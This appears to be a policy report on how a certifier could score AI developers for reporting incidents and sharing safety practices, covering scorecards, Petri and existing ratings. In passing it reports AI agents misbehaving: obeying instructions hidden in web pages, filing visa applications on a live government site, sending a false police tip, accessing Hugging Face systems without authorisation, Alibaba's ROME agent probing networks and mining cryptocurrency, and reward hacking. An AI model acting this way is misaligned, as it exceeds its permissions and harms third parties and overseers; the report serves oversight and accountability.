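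This definition excludes several kinds of harm. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the hijacking is not itself a control incident. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice may not have broken any control. A certifier that adopted the definition unchanged would give no credit for reporting either kind of harm. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although the agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy such agents.

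A second definition comes from *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), which studies reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, rail and health care. It classifies incidents by their effects. An event that harmed someone is a harm event, and one that could have caused harm but did not is a near miss. Under this definition, the 20 visa applications that Anthropic's model filed on a live government website would probably be near misses, because the State Department processed none of them. Under the agencies' definition they look like control incidents, as Hoefer observes, because the model had left its practice environment. A certifier has to impose one definition, because companies that could choose between the two could make their records look better without changing anything.

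Wei and Heim describe reporting systems along seven dimensions. The last column of the table shows one way to apply their options to a certificate.

| Dimension | Options | A choice that suits certification |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning |
| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, other outsiders, companies, employees, governments | The company reports to a sharing body and takes reports from its staff, users and outsiders |
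| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | All three, with details useful to attackers held back |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazards, situations, near misses or harm events | Near misses and harm events |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary, beyond what the law requires |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, so that the certifier knows who reported |
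| What follows a report | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Information sharing and audit |

In the fourth row, a hazard is a flaw within a system, and a situation arises when something outside the system is exposed to that flaw. For example, a test environment with a faulty firewall has a hazard, and running an agent in it creates a situation. Crediting hazard reports would mean crediting reports of every software bug, so near misses seem a more sensible minimum for credit.

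The first row matters most for the score. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely combine learning and accountability, because the two usually require opposite designs. People will not volunteer reports to a body that may fine them for what they describe. A certifier must do some judging, since it has to be able to refuse a certificate, but it can judge how a company handled an incident and leave punishment for the incident itself to regulators and courts. A company should not lose marks merely because something went wrong.

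Neither source is a finished set of criteria. Some of the federal practices apply only "where possible", which gives an assessor little basis for failing anyone. The agencies leave work on severity scores for the future and ask each organisation to devise its own way of scoring severity, so a company could class its worst failure as minor. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people, also lists evidence collection and incident sharing as areas for future work. Some of the groundwork that Agarwal and Nene found missing in their five-layer framework is still unfinished.

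### What to score instead

A certifier could begin by checking whether the company's reporting system works. The company should have written definitions of an incident, people responsible for applying them, and ways for staff and outsiders to report what they see. The federal agencies recommend all of these, along with drills. Outside channels matter because no single group sees everything. In a longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) cite a study estimating that American aviation's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Some AI developers, by contrast, give users no way to report harm.

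Documents can describe a system that nobody uses, so an assessor should test the system itself. One way is to plant harmless events, such as a simulated agent trying to reach a forbidden server, and count how many the company notices. If A caught 16 of 20 planted events, its estimated detection rate would be 80%. Its internal log lists 40 incidents, so dividing by 0.8 gives an estimated total of 50. If B caught 6 of 20, its 30 logged incidents would imply a total of 100. By this estimate, B had more incidents than A, although it filed fewer reports.

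With only 20 planted events, the estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 56% to 94% for A and 12% to 54% for B. These ranges do not overlap, but the resulting ranges for total incidents do (42 to 71 for A and 55 to 252 for B), so it is safer to score the detection rate than the estimated total. A company could game the test by learning in advance what the assessor will plant, or by tuning its monitors to those events, so the assessor should vary the events and plant them on unannounced dates. Real incidents may also be harder to spot than planted ones.

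Speed is easier to measure, but the result depends on the starting point. Anthropic took about two months to detect its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police and told them soon afterwards. The response was fairly quick measured from detection, but slow measured from the event. An assessor needs the times of the event, the first alert or complaint, the decision to treat it as an incident, and each notification. According to Hoefer, the federal agencies ask for tamper-resistant logs, which would make these times harder to alter.

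If reporting time is counted from official discovery, a company can look fast by leaving alerts unexamined. Counting from the first alert prevents this. A company can also file quickly but include almost nothing, so the assessor should look separately for a prompt first notice and a fuller account later. It can lower its average by filing trivial reports quickly. Nine such reports filed after one day and a serious one filed after 90 days average just under ten days, so the slowest serious case is more revealing. A heavy penalty for late detection would discourage companies from searching their old logs for incidents, so the certifier could exempt incidents found this way.

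Including near misses lets others learn before anybody is hurt. Hoefer notes that an accident shows what failed once, while near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly. The assessor would need access to the company's internal log, its rules for classifying events and a sample of the underlying records. The assessor could then reclassify the sample without seeing the company's labels. This would catch cases where the company had labeled an event a near miss even though an agent had broken its controls.

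A company might relabel incidents as near misses to hide their seriousness, or flood the sharing body with reports of events that never came close to causing harm. Setting a target, such as ten near misses for every incident, would encourage both. The certifier should instead ask whether the company shares the near misses that would teach others something, and whether it can explain why it left out the rest. This requires judgement, and assessors will sometimes disagree.

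Judgement matters even more in scoring root-cause analysis, which explains why an incident happened and what could have prevented it. During an evaluation in 2026, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, objects to the common description of these agents as "going rogue". Developers train agents to persist with difficult tasks, and OpenAI had given these agents considerable freedom in how they pursued their task. Blaming the agents' autonomy draws attention away from the conditions OpenAI set.

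A good analysis would identify conditions that the company could change, such as the agent's permissions, instructions and network access, and explain why the safeguards did not stop the agent sooner. An assessor would need the agent's logs, records of the test's configuration and interviews with the engineers. A company could submit a polished analysis of an easy case, or blame a contractor or a model it has already retired. To limit this, the assessor should choose which incidents to examine and check the explanation against the logs. Having two assessors grade the same analysis independently would show how much the grade depends on the assessor.

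An analysis is of little use unless the company acts on it. Under the federal guidance, organisations should verify and strengthen containment before they restart an agent after an incident. An assessor can look at records of what the company changed, but repeating the conditions that caused the failure gives better evidence, because a company may have completed many minor repairs and postponed the important one. The assessor should also vary those conditions, since the company may have blocked the one website that its agent reached and left similar sites open. Some flaws in AI models have no quick fix, as Musser and colleagues pointed out, so the certifier should also give credit for restricting what a system can do until its developer finds a fix.

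The last measure is whether a company uses what others share. Of the six, it is the closest to the purpose of sharing, and even a company without incidents of its own can do well on it. An assessor might choose three incidents published by other developers and ask what the company did after reading about each. For example, after reading about the visa applications, a developer might have checked whether its agents could reach live websites when a practice version failed to load. As evidence, the company would provide a dated record of its decision and then demonstrate any change it made.

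A company could game this by marking every outside report "reviewed, not applicable", or by claiming credit for changes it had already planned. Asking for technical reasons helps with the first problem, and checking dates helps with the second. Assessors should also be fair about what a company could have learned. Wei and Heim found that existing public databases of AI incidents often lack the information needed to learn from them, and a company can't be expected to copy a fix that the original report did not describe.

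### A model scorecard

The scorecard below gives each measure up to two points. A company passes with at least eight points out of twelve and no zeros.

| Measure | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working reporting system | Catches fewer than half of the planted events | Catches at least half | Catches at least 80%, and reports from staff and outsiders reach the right people |
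| Speed | Cannot show when serious incidents began or when it first had a warning | Gives prompt notice after the first warning | Also sends a full account on time and detects serious incidents quickly |
| Near misses | Shares none of those in its log | Shares useful ones, but misclassifies more than a tenth of the sample | Shares useful ones and misclassifies a tenth or less |
| Root-cause analysis | Stops at the model's behaviour or one person's mistake | Identifies conditions the company could change | Also explains why safeguards failed, with support from the logs |
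| Repairs | The original failure happens again when the assessor repeats the test | The original failure no longer happens, or the company has restricted the system | Similar failures no longer happen either |
| Use of others' lessons | Keeps no record of decisions about outside incidents | Records decisions with reasons | Demonstrates changes, or gives sound technical reasons for making none |

The number of incidents does not affect the score. If a company has had no incidents or near misses, the assessor can use a drill to score its speed, analysis and repairs. The assessor should then leave out the near-miss row and lower the pass mark proportionally. The point values and thresholds are illustrative, and a certifier would need to test them on real companies before relying on them.

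The rule against zeros stops a company from making up for poor detection with well-written reports. It also requires assessors to examine every measure. OSHA once let two regions review only one or two of the VPP's four elements at a time, to save staff. It dropped the practice after finding that the elements were too closely related to assess separately. The same is true of these measures, because a company can respond quickly to incidents or analyze them carefully only if it notices them.

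With 20 planted events and the detection rates in the example, B would score zero on the first measure and fail in about 19 out of 20 tests, although it files fewer than half as many reports as A. A would score zero in fewer than one in a thousand tests. To find out that B reports only half of the incidents it detects, an assessor would still need to compare B's internal log with what it has shared.

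## Judging whether a shared practice deserves credit

Companies share too few incident reports but may publish too many best practices, because publishing a method makes a company look good whether or not the method works. They also have reason to publish an attractive overview while keeping from rivals the details needed to apply the method. If a certifier gave credit for every publication, it would probably receive many overviews without those details.

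Publishers are also poor judges of their own work. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), the executive director calls the Forum's technical reports on managing frontier AI risk "the most comprehensive and in-depth resource to date". That may be true, but a certifier could not rely on the Forum's own assessment. The Forum has also warned that sharing schemes with vague aims can burden their members with "low-value noise".

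### What badges for open data achieved

The journal *Psychological Science* has already tried rewarding researchers for sharing data. From January 2014, it put a badge on papers whose data were in an open repository. *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* (Kidwell, Lazarević et al., 2016) compared the journal with four psychology journals that offered no badge. The share of its papers reporting open data rose from 2.5% before the change to 39% in the first half of 2015, while the other journals stayed at around 2% to 3%. Badged papers were also more likely to have complete data. Among papers whose authors said they had posted data on a repository or website, 38 of the 46 with a badge had complete data, compared with 7 of the 18 without one.

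The journal changed several other policies at about the same time, so badges may not explain the whole increase. In a randomised trial, *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?*, Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett (2020) offered a badge to one group of medical authors and not to another, and found no effect. Authors shared their data openly for 2 of 57 papers in the group offered badges and 2 of 54 in the other. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it would probably have detected a rise as large as the one at *Psychological Science*.

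The badge also guaranteed less than readers might have assumed. Hardwicke, Bohn and colleagues (2021), in *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges*, tried to repeat some of the published calculations in 25 badged papers with apparently usable data. They succeeded with 9 papers unaided and with 6 more after contacting the authors. The most common problem was an unclear description of the analysis. None of the errors seemed to undermine a paper's conclusions. The journal had checked that the data were available but had taken authors' word that others could repeat the results. An AI certifier should likewise expect companies to meet the criteria it checks and to be less careful about the rest.

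### Four questions for an assessor

Nuclear power has a stricter test. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends expert teams to review power plants, and a plant can propose practices it thinks it does well. Under the IAEA's *OSART Guidelines* (2022), the team may call something a "good practice" only if it is already in use, is novel, has a proven benefit, would work elsewhere and does not contradict a problem found in the review. Something that works well but falls short of this standard can count as a "good performance". The IAEA has published 606 good practices from 73 reviews between 2006 and 2019, about eight per review. It is hard to tell how selective that is without knowing how many the plants proposed.

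An AI certifier could ask four questions along similar lines.

| Question | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the organisation follow the practice itself? | Internal records from model releases that the assessor chose | A published policy or a statement by the company |
| Does it work? | Tests by outsiders with no stake in the result | The company's own success stories |
| Is it described well enough to copy? | An outsider uses the released tools, data and instructions without help | A summary that omits the working detail |
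| Have others adopted it? | Rivals, governments or standards bodies use it and can explain what they changed | Downloads, citations or endorsements |

Checking whether a company follows its own practice requires access to the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists the sources a reviewer could use, from organisation charts and internal reports to staff interviews, monitoring systems and code. An organisation chart may show who is supposed to run a safety test, but a reviewer needs the test's records to confirm that someone ran it before the model's release. Certifiers don't always check this thoroughly. The RAI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI* describes a 2023 Canadian pilot that relied mainly on the applicant's answers and documents, with another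 company helping to test some of the controls.

Homewood and colleagues separate compliance from adequacy because a company can faithfully follow a useless practice. An American registry of mental health and addiction programmes shows the risk of listing methods without good evidence that they work. Green-Hennessy (2018) reports in *Suspension of the National Registry of Evidence-Based Programs and Practices* that the federal agency in charge stopped requiring minimum research standards in 2015 and introduced an "inconclusive" rating for programmes with weak evidence. Several programmes with that rating then advertised their listing. The agency later suspended the registry, criticising its rigour, although about three-quarters of the programmes had been reviewed under the stricter earlier rules.

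A certifier should therefore keep unproven methods off its list of credited practices. These methods could go in a separate library, since other developers may still want to read about them. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a curated hub of trusted AI security tools and guidance as the most cost-effective priority in their field.

To find out whether others can copy a practice, the assessor could give the published material to an engineer from outside the company and see how much of it they can reproduce. This need not take much time. Hardwicke and colleagues spent a median of seven hours on each paper, though an AI safety method would often take longer.

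Adoption is the least reliable of the four measures, because companies may copy a method just because it is fashionable or cheap. Measuring adoption also puts new methods at a disadvantage, whereas the IAEA's test favours them. A certifier should count adoption in a practice's favour but not require it.

One way to judge a practice is to score each question from zero to two. A practice gets no points on a question if there is no evidence or the evidence is unfavourable, one if the evidence is mixed or comes only from the organisation, and two if outsiders have confirmed the answer. It earns no credit if it scores zero on use, effectiveness or description. Otherwise it earns full credit for six or more of the eight possible points and half credit for fewer. These thresholds are illustrative.

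### Three practices from 2025 and 2026

The table applies this scale to a testing tool, an industry report and a promise in a safety framework, using public evidence.

| Practice | Use | Effectiveness | Description | Adoption | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Petri testing tool | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Full |
| Frontier Model Forum's report on mitigations, claimed by a member | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
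| Anthropic's commitment to pause | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |

Anthropic released Petri as open-source software in October 2025. In Petri, an AI model called the auditor invents a scenario and plays it out with the model under test, and another model, the judge, scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. That statement earns one point for use, and test records from releases chosen by an assessor could earn the other. Petri gets both points for description because outside researchers have run it. It also gets both for adoption because the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

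The evidence on whether Petri works is mixed. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements for tools of this kind. Their scores should distinguish a safe model from a version with its refusals removed, depend more on the model under test than on the auditor or judge, and stabilize when the test is repeated. Petri met all three requirements, as did the researchers' own tool, SimpleAudit.

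Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) found in *Audit tools of the trade* that Petri's scores could change greatly with the material given to the auditor, even when the tested model stayed the same. One test measured reward hacking, in which a coding agent uses an unintended workaround to complete an impossible task. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average score for one pairing of auditor and tested model fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when the auditor also received some real software code. For another pairing, it rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor received transcripts from a related test.

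The two studies are compatible. Petri can help compare models under a fixed set-up, but its scores do not measure how often a model misbehaves in general. Even the comparisons need care, because Gautam and colleagues used SimpleAudit and found that changing the auditor could change the measured difference between models. Petri would therefore earn full credit as a way to find and compare worrying behaviour, but not as a way to measure how often it occurs.

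Anthropic has also kept changing the tool. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures to keep models from detecting that they were being tested. After a third version, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep Petri independent of any AI developer. Anthropic could keep its credit for releasing the tool, but later versions would need new tests, and Meridian would get the credit for improving the tool.

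The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) covers common ways to reduce the risks of advanced models, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data or making a trained model "unlearn" it. The report is more useful to other developers because the Forum acknowledges that researchers are still studying how well these methods work, and that they can fail if someone supplies the missing knowledge later. But listing the methods does not show that any particular member uses them, so a member that cited only the report would score zero for use. A member could earn credit by opening its own data-filtering records to an assessor and publishing its test results. The methods were already common before the report, so their popularity is not evidence that the report spread them.

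The third example comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing catastrophic risks first published in September 2023. The policy implied that Anthropic would pause development or deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also feared that stopping while others continued would put less careful developers in the lead.

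The pause would have been hard to credit even before February. The IAEA's test covers practices in use, whereas this was a promise about a situation that might never arise. Anthropic's review of the policy describes safeguards the company built but mentions no pause. An escape clause also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause was unlikely.

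Safeguards built under the same policy have a better claim to credit. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter protections, including classifiers that block content related to chemical and biological weapons, and some other companies have since built similar classifiers. Williams and Freund report that version 3.0 did not lower any existing protections. A certifier should therefore assess each practice in a framework separately. Homewood and colleagues similarly suggest that reviewers turn a framework into a list of controls and check whether the company has implemented each one.

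When a company drops a credited practice, its credit for that practice should end the same day. The certifier should not add a penalty for announcing the change, because that would encourage companies to keep promises on paper that they no longer intend to honour. The certifier would also need prompt notice of revisions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026 (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026), so an annual assessment could have missed several changes.

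### Objections to rewarding publication

Publishing a safety method can help attackers get around it. Publishing test scenarios can also let a developer train its model to pass them without making the model safer. A certifier can reduce these risks by giving as much credit for sharing sensitive details with a restricted group as for publishing them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange information about vulnerabilities under an agreement that limits its use to safety and security purposes. However, developers outside the group don't receive the details shared within it.

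Assessors can leak information too. Homewood and colleagues cite a case in which an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. They recommend measures such as vetting assessors, logging the files they open and having them read sensitive documents in a secure room. These measures reduce the risk, but a certifier should still ask for no more detail than it needs.

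Practices that competitors write together can raise antitrust concerns. For example, an agreement on how long to test models before release might delay products. The certifier can lower this risk by crediting what each company decides and does on its own and giving no extra points for signing a joint agreement.

Joint practices can also turn a weak standard into the norm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and a company that adopted the best provision for each criterion from any of the frameworks would score only 54%. These figures depend on the evaluators' choice of criteria, but they suggest that matching one's peers is a low standard. That standard can also fall further. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said that Anthropic, OpenAI,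 Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

A certifier can guard against this by judging practices on their results, not on how they compare with the industry average. For the same reason, widespread adoption should not make up for a lack of evidence that a practice works. Judging by results won't fully solve the problem while evidence on many AI safety methods is thin, because the certifier may have little besides current practice to base its criteria on.

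Finally, credit for publication favours large companies, which can afford to write up their methods and are well known enough for others to copy them. Homewood and colleagues add that some costs of a review are fixed however narrow its scope, so smaller companies may not be able to afford one. To limit the advantage of size, the certifier could count only each company's best two practices in a year. It could also give as much credit for testing someone else's method as for publishing a new one, even if the result is negative. Teams at universities and research institutes ran the outside tests of Petri, which gave other developers a better idea of how far to trust its scores.

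## What current AI ratings and standards give credit for

Several organisations rate AI companies on their openness or certify how they manage AI. They give companies a lot of credit for publishing documents and signing commitments, but very little for telling others about their failures.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. For the summer edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains from public documents, press reports and a survey that five of the nine companies returned. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. A company's domain score is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

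Reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters within a domain. They also depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful".

One of the six domains is information sharing and public messaging, which has ten indicators.

| Indicator | What earns credit | Situation in summer 2026 |
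|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Publishing the standing instructions that steer a deployed model | Anthropic and xAI publish some of theirs |
| Behaviour specification | Publishing a detailed account of how a model should behave | Anthropic and OpenAI do |
| Hiroshima Process | Submitting a report | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did |
| EU code of practice | Signing it | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed; xAI signed one chapter |
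| Seoul commitments | Signing a 2024 pledge to publish a safety framework | All signed except DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud |
| Survey | Returning the institute's own survey | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai did |
| Superintelligence statement | Endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe | Z.ai's chief executive signed; no other company's leaders did |
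| Serious incident reporting | Commitments, procedures and a record of reporting | Varies widely |
| Extreme risks | Speaking publicly about catastrophic risks | Anthropic among the most consistent, Mistral the most dismissive |
| Public policy | Supporting AI safety laws | Anthropic mostly supportive, OpenAI and Google DeepMind more hostile |

Half of these indicators reward a company for signing or submitting something. Z.ai and Mistral, for example, signed the Seoul commitments but have not published the frameworks they promised. Only one indicator deals directly with incidents.

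Anthropic received a B+ in this domain, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and Meta a D+. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI received a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral a D-. Incident reporting probably had little influence on these grades, since the reviewers' grading scale does not mention it. To earn an A, a company has to publish detailed information about safety and governance, cooperate with outside evaluators and advocate stronger safety standards. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the reviewers' comments on this domain covers system prompts, lobbying and executives' public statements, but not incident reports. In its main recommendations to the nine companies, the institute urges only OpenAI to commit to notifying authorities, and only when a model crosses a risk threshold.

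If reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally, incident reporting would make up one-tenth of one-sixth of the overall score, or about 1.7%. A company that went from an F to an A on that indicator would gain about 0.07 points overall, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. By comparison, Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.38 points.

### What the index accepts as incident reporting

The institute's definition of incident reporting covers near misses, large-scale misuse and scheming by models, and includes sharing with governments, other developers and the public. The institute looks for clear thresholds, documented procedures and published reports on recent incidents.

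The evidence it found is thinner than this definition suggests:

- Anthropic has described how it identifies serious incidents and reports them to authorities. It also published three reports in 2025 on people misusing its Claude models.
- OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body, despite its duties under Californian law. The institute lists nine OpenAI reports on malicious use since February 2024, but it seems to have counted one about an Iranian influence operation twice.
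- Google DeepMind says it aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious risk that it has not reduced. The institute lists one report on misuse, from January 2025.
- Meta has promised to update its published safety report on a model after a major incident involving that model.
- The institute found nothing for xAI or Mistral. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, it describes Chinese reporting rules instead of anything the companies have done.

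The published reports are almost entirely about outsiders who misused a model. They can help other developers recognise the same attackers, but they show the company catching wrongdoers, which is less embarrassing than admitting that its own test environment was open to the internet. A company could do well on this indicator without disclosing any of its own mistakes.

The institute also lists the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement as evidence for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Forum announced in February 2026 that members had shared information under the agreement, but it did not say which members had done so or what kinds of incident the information covered. All four companies therefore have the same entry. A member that only read other members' reports would look as good as one that wrote them, so the index does nothing here to discourage free riding.

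### How disclosure can count against a company

Another domain, current harms, has an indicator on major safety incidents, so a company that discloses an incident may gain credit in one domain and lose it in the other. The grading sheets the institute gave its reviewers contain two useful cases.

In September 2025 Anthropic detected that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Anthropic's coding agent to try to break into about thirty organisations. The information-sharing sheet lists Anthropic's November report on this as an example of telling the public about an incident. The current-harms sheet lists it as a large-scale cybersecurity incident, with a note that Anthropic won praise for its openness but that critics wanted more technical detail.

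Alibaba received less recognition for disclosing a failure of its own. During training, its ROME agent probed internal networks, opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, without instructions to do any of this. Alibaba's firewall detected the activity, and its researchers described the episode in a paper. Other developers who train agents could learn a lot from this, but the incident appears only on the harms sheet. Alibaba's entry on incident reporting cites Chinese law and doesn't mention the paper.

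Reviewers gave Alibaba a C- for current harms, commenting that it had "properly addressed" the problem, and a D for information sharing. An apparent mistake may have helped its current harms grade. The harms sheet lists emergency drills, a response plan and a round-the-clock duty roster for Alibaba, citing the company survey. But Alibaba did not return the survey, and the wording matches Z.ai's answers.

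Most other incidents on the harms sheet became public through lawsuits, prosecutors, journalists or outside researchers, so the companies involved would have appeared there even if they had stayed silent. The conflict matters most for incidents like ROME's, which outsiders might never have discovered.

The institute asks reviewers to consider how openly a company disclosed an incident and whether it fixed the problem, but the grading scale for current harms covers only failures, safeguards and harm. An A requires "no meaningful safety failures", which favours companies that don't disclose theirs.

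Suppose that disclosing an incident raises a company's mark for incident reporting by one point and lowers its mark for major safety incidents by one point. With equal weights, the company's overall score falls very slightly. It gains 1/60 of a point for reporting and loses 1/54 for the incident, because the harms domain has nine indicators instead of ten.

Reviewers grade whole domains, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether either disclosure lowered the grade of the company that made it. Anthropic had the highest grade in both domains, which suggests that reporting the espionage campaign did it little damage. Customers have good reason to want to know how much harm a company's systems have caused, but averaging a grade for harm with one for candour weakens the reward for candour. A certifier could avoid this problem by keeping the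 two grades separate.

### Whether companies changed their conduct

In the previous edition of the index, from December 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Six months later, Anthropic had described its procedures and Meta had made its promise about updating safety reports. Google DeepMind's and xAI's records had barely changed. OpenAI had published another report on malicious use but still had no written notification policy, and xAI had, for the first time, failed to return the survey.

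Anthropic's new procedures were the clearest improvement, but they set out how the company complies with Californian and European law, so those laws are a more likely cause than the index. It is also hard to isolate the effect of a rating when all of the largest developers receive one.

The next edition may offer a better test, because the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the summer edition on 3 June 2026, before companies disclosed most of the year's break-ins by AI agents. Reviewers will have to decide whether a company that volunteers such an incident deserves a better grade than one that discloses it after a newspaper asks, as Google did. At the start of December, the institute still listed the summer edition on its home page.

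### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) leaves less to reviewers' discretion. It scores companies out of 100 on 100 indicators, each covering something a company could disclose about its flagship model. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself and its release; and 36 cover its use after release.

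The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven companies prepared their own transparency reports, and the researchers gathered information on the other six. They then worked with companies to clarify practices and improve disclosures.

Only two of the 100 indicators directly concern incidents. They cover whether the company discloses major security incidents involving the model and whether it discloses misuse. Both belong to a group on monitoring after release that the researchers added in 2025. The same group also gives credit for bug bounties and other channels for outsiders to report problems to the company.

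A company could disclose nothing about incidents and still score 98. The indicators also leave out much of what other developers would want to know. None is devoted to near misses or to confidential sharing with other developers, and it is unclear where an accident with no attacker or malicious user would fit, such as the visa applications that Anthropic's model filed.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, close to the first edition's 37 in 2023. Part of the fall reflects changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the centre that publishes the index, explains that the researchers made several indicators harder to meet and added others. They also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which received 14 points each.

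New entrants explain only part of the fall. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Anthropic, Google and Amazon each lost between 2 and 6. Stricter criteria may also account for some of these losses, but a few companies clearly became less open. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

There is better evidence that the index can change what companies do than there is for the AI Safety Index. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The companies wrote these reports for the index, so it is hard to attribute the disclosures to anything else. However, the new information was mainly about data workers, computing power and usage policies, not incidents. The lower scores in 2025 also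 suggest that companies may not keep up this effort each year.

Five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low position but have little to gain from a high one. This is plausible, but they did not test it by asking the companies or changing their incentives. Large developers may also have more valuable secrets or more lawsuits to worry about. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), attributes transparency mainly to each company's own priorities, not to incentives across the industry.

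The three top-scoring companies, IBM (with a score of 95), Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. They may score well because business customers ask more questions before they buy, or simply because they have fewer secrets to protect. If customers are the reason, a certificate for sharing would do more where buyers require it than where it only affects a company's place in a ranking.

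### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, published in December 2023, for how an organisation manages AI. When a company applies for the certificate, an outside auditor checks that it has the policies and procedures the standard requires and that staff follow them. Auditors normally return every year and fully reassess the company every three years.

An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, which are measures for managing AI risks. Four of them bear on incident reporting:

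| Control | What the company does | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of concerns | Sets up a process for raising concerns about its role with AI systems | The company |
| External reporting | Gives outsiders a way to report harmful effects | The company |
| Communication of incidents | Writes a plan for telling users about incidents | Users |
| Information for interested parties | Documents what it has to report about its AI systems | Those to whom it owes a report, such as regulators |

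"External reporting" is a misleading name, because the information flows into the company. None of the four controls requires a company to tell other developers anything. A company that told its users about every incident but hid them all from its competitors could still be certified.

Companies can also leave out controls they consider unnecessary, as long as they justify the decision in a document that the auditor reviews. The standard has no points or weights. A company either gets the certificate or does not, and it gets no extra credit for communicating well about incidents.

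ISO/IEC 27001, an older standard for information security, goes a little further. One of its controls is to keep in contact with specialist security groups and professional associations. A similar control for AI would at least give companies a forum for sharing, though it would not require them to contribute.

An auditor's visit provides stronger evidence than a survey answer, but outsiders see little of what the auditor finds. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate. That December, the Future of Life Institute still found no public information on how Anthropic reported serious incidents. A certified company can keep its incident plan private, so a customer can infer little about sharing from the certificate. There is no good evidence that certification under this standard has led companies to share more incidents with each other.

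### The Hiroshima Process reporting framework

The G7's Hiroshima Process, begun in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. One of the code's eleven actions is to work towards sharing information and reporting incidents. In February 2025 the OECD launched a framework for developers to report on their own conduct.

Developers answer a questionnaire covering seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes their answers in full. The questionnaire covers both kinds of sharing that a certificate might reward: sharing information about vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and sharing research and best practices.

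Developers describe how they share information but don't have to show anything they have shared. They receive no grade, and no independent auditor checks their answers. A developer that gives a vague answer, or admits that it shares nothing, has still taken part, and the AI Safety Index gives credit for taking part.

Participation is also uneven. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made substantive submissions by June 2026, while Meta, xAI and Mistral had made none. The institute noted that the three Chinese companies are based outside the G7.

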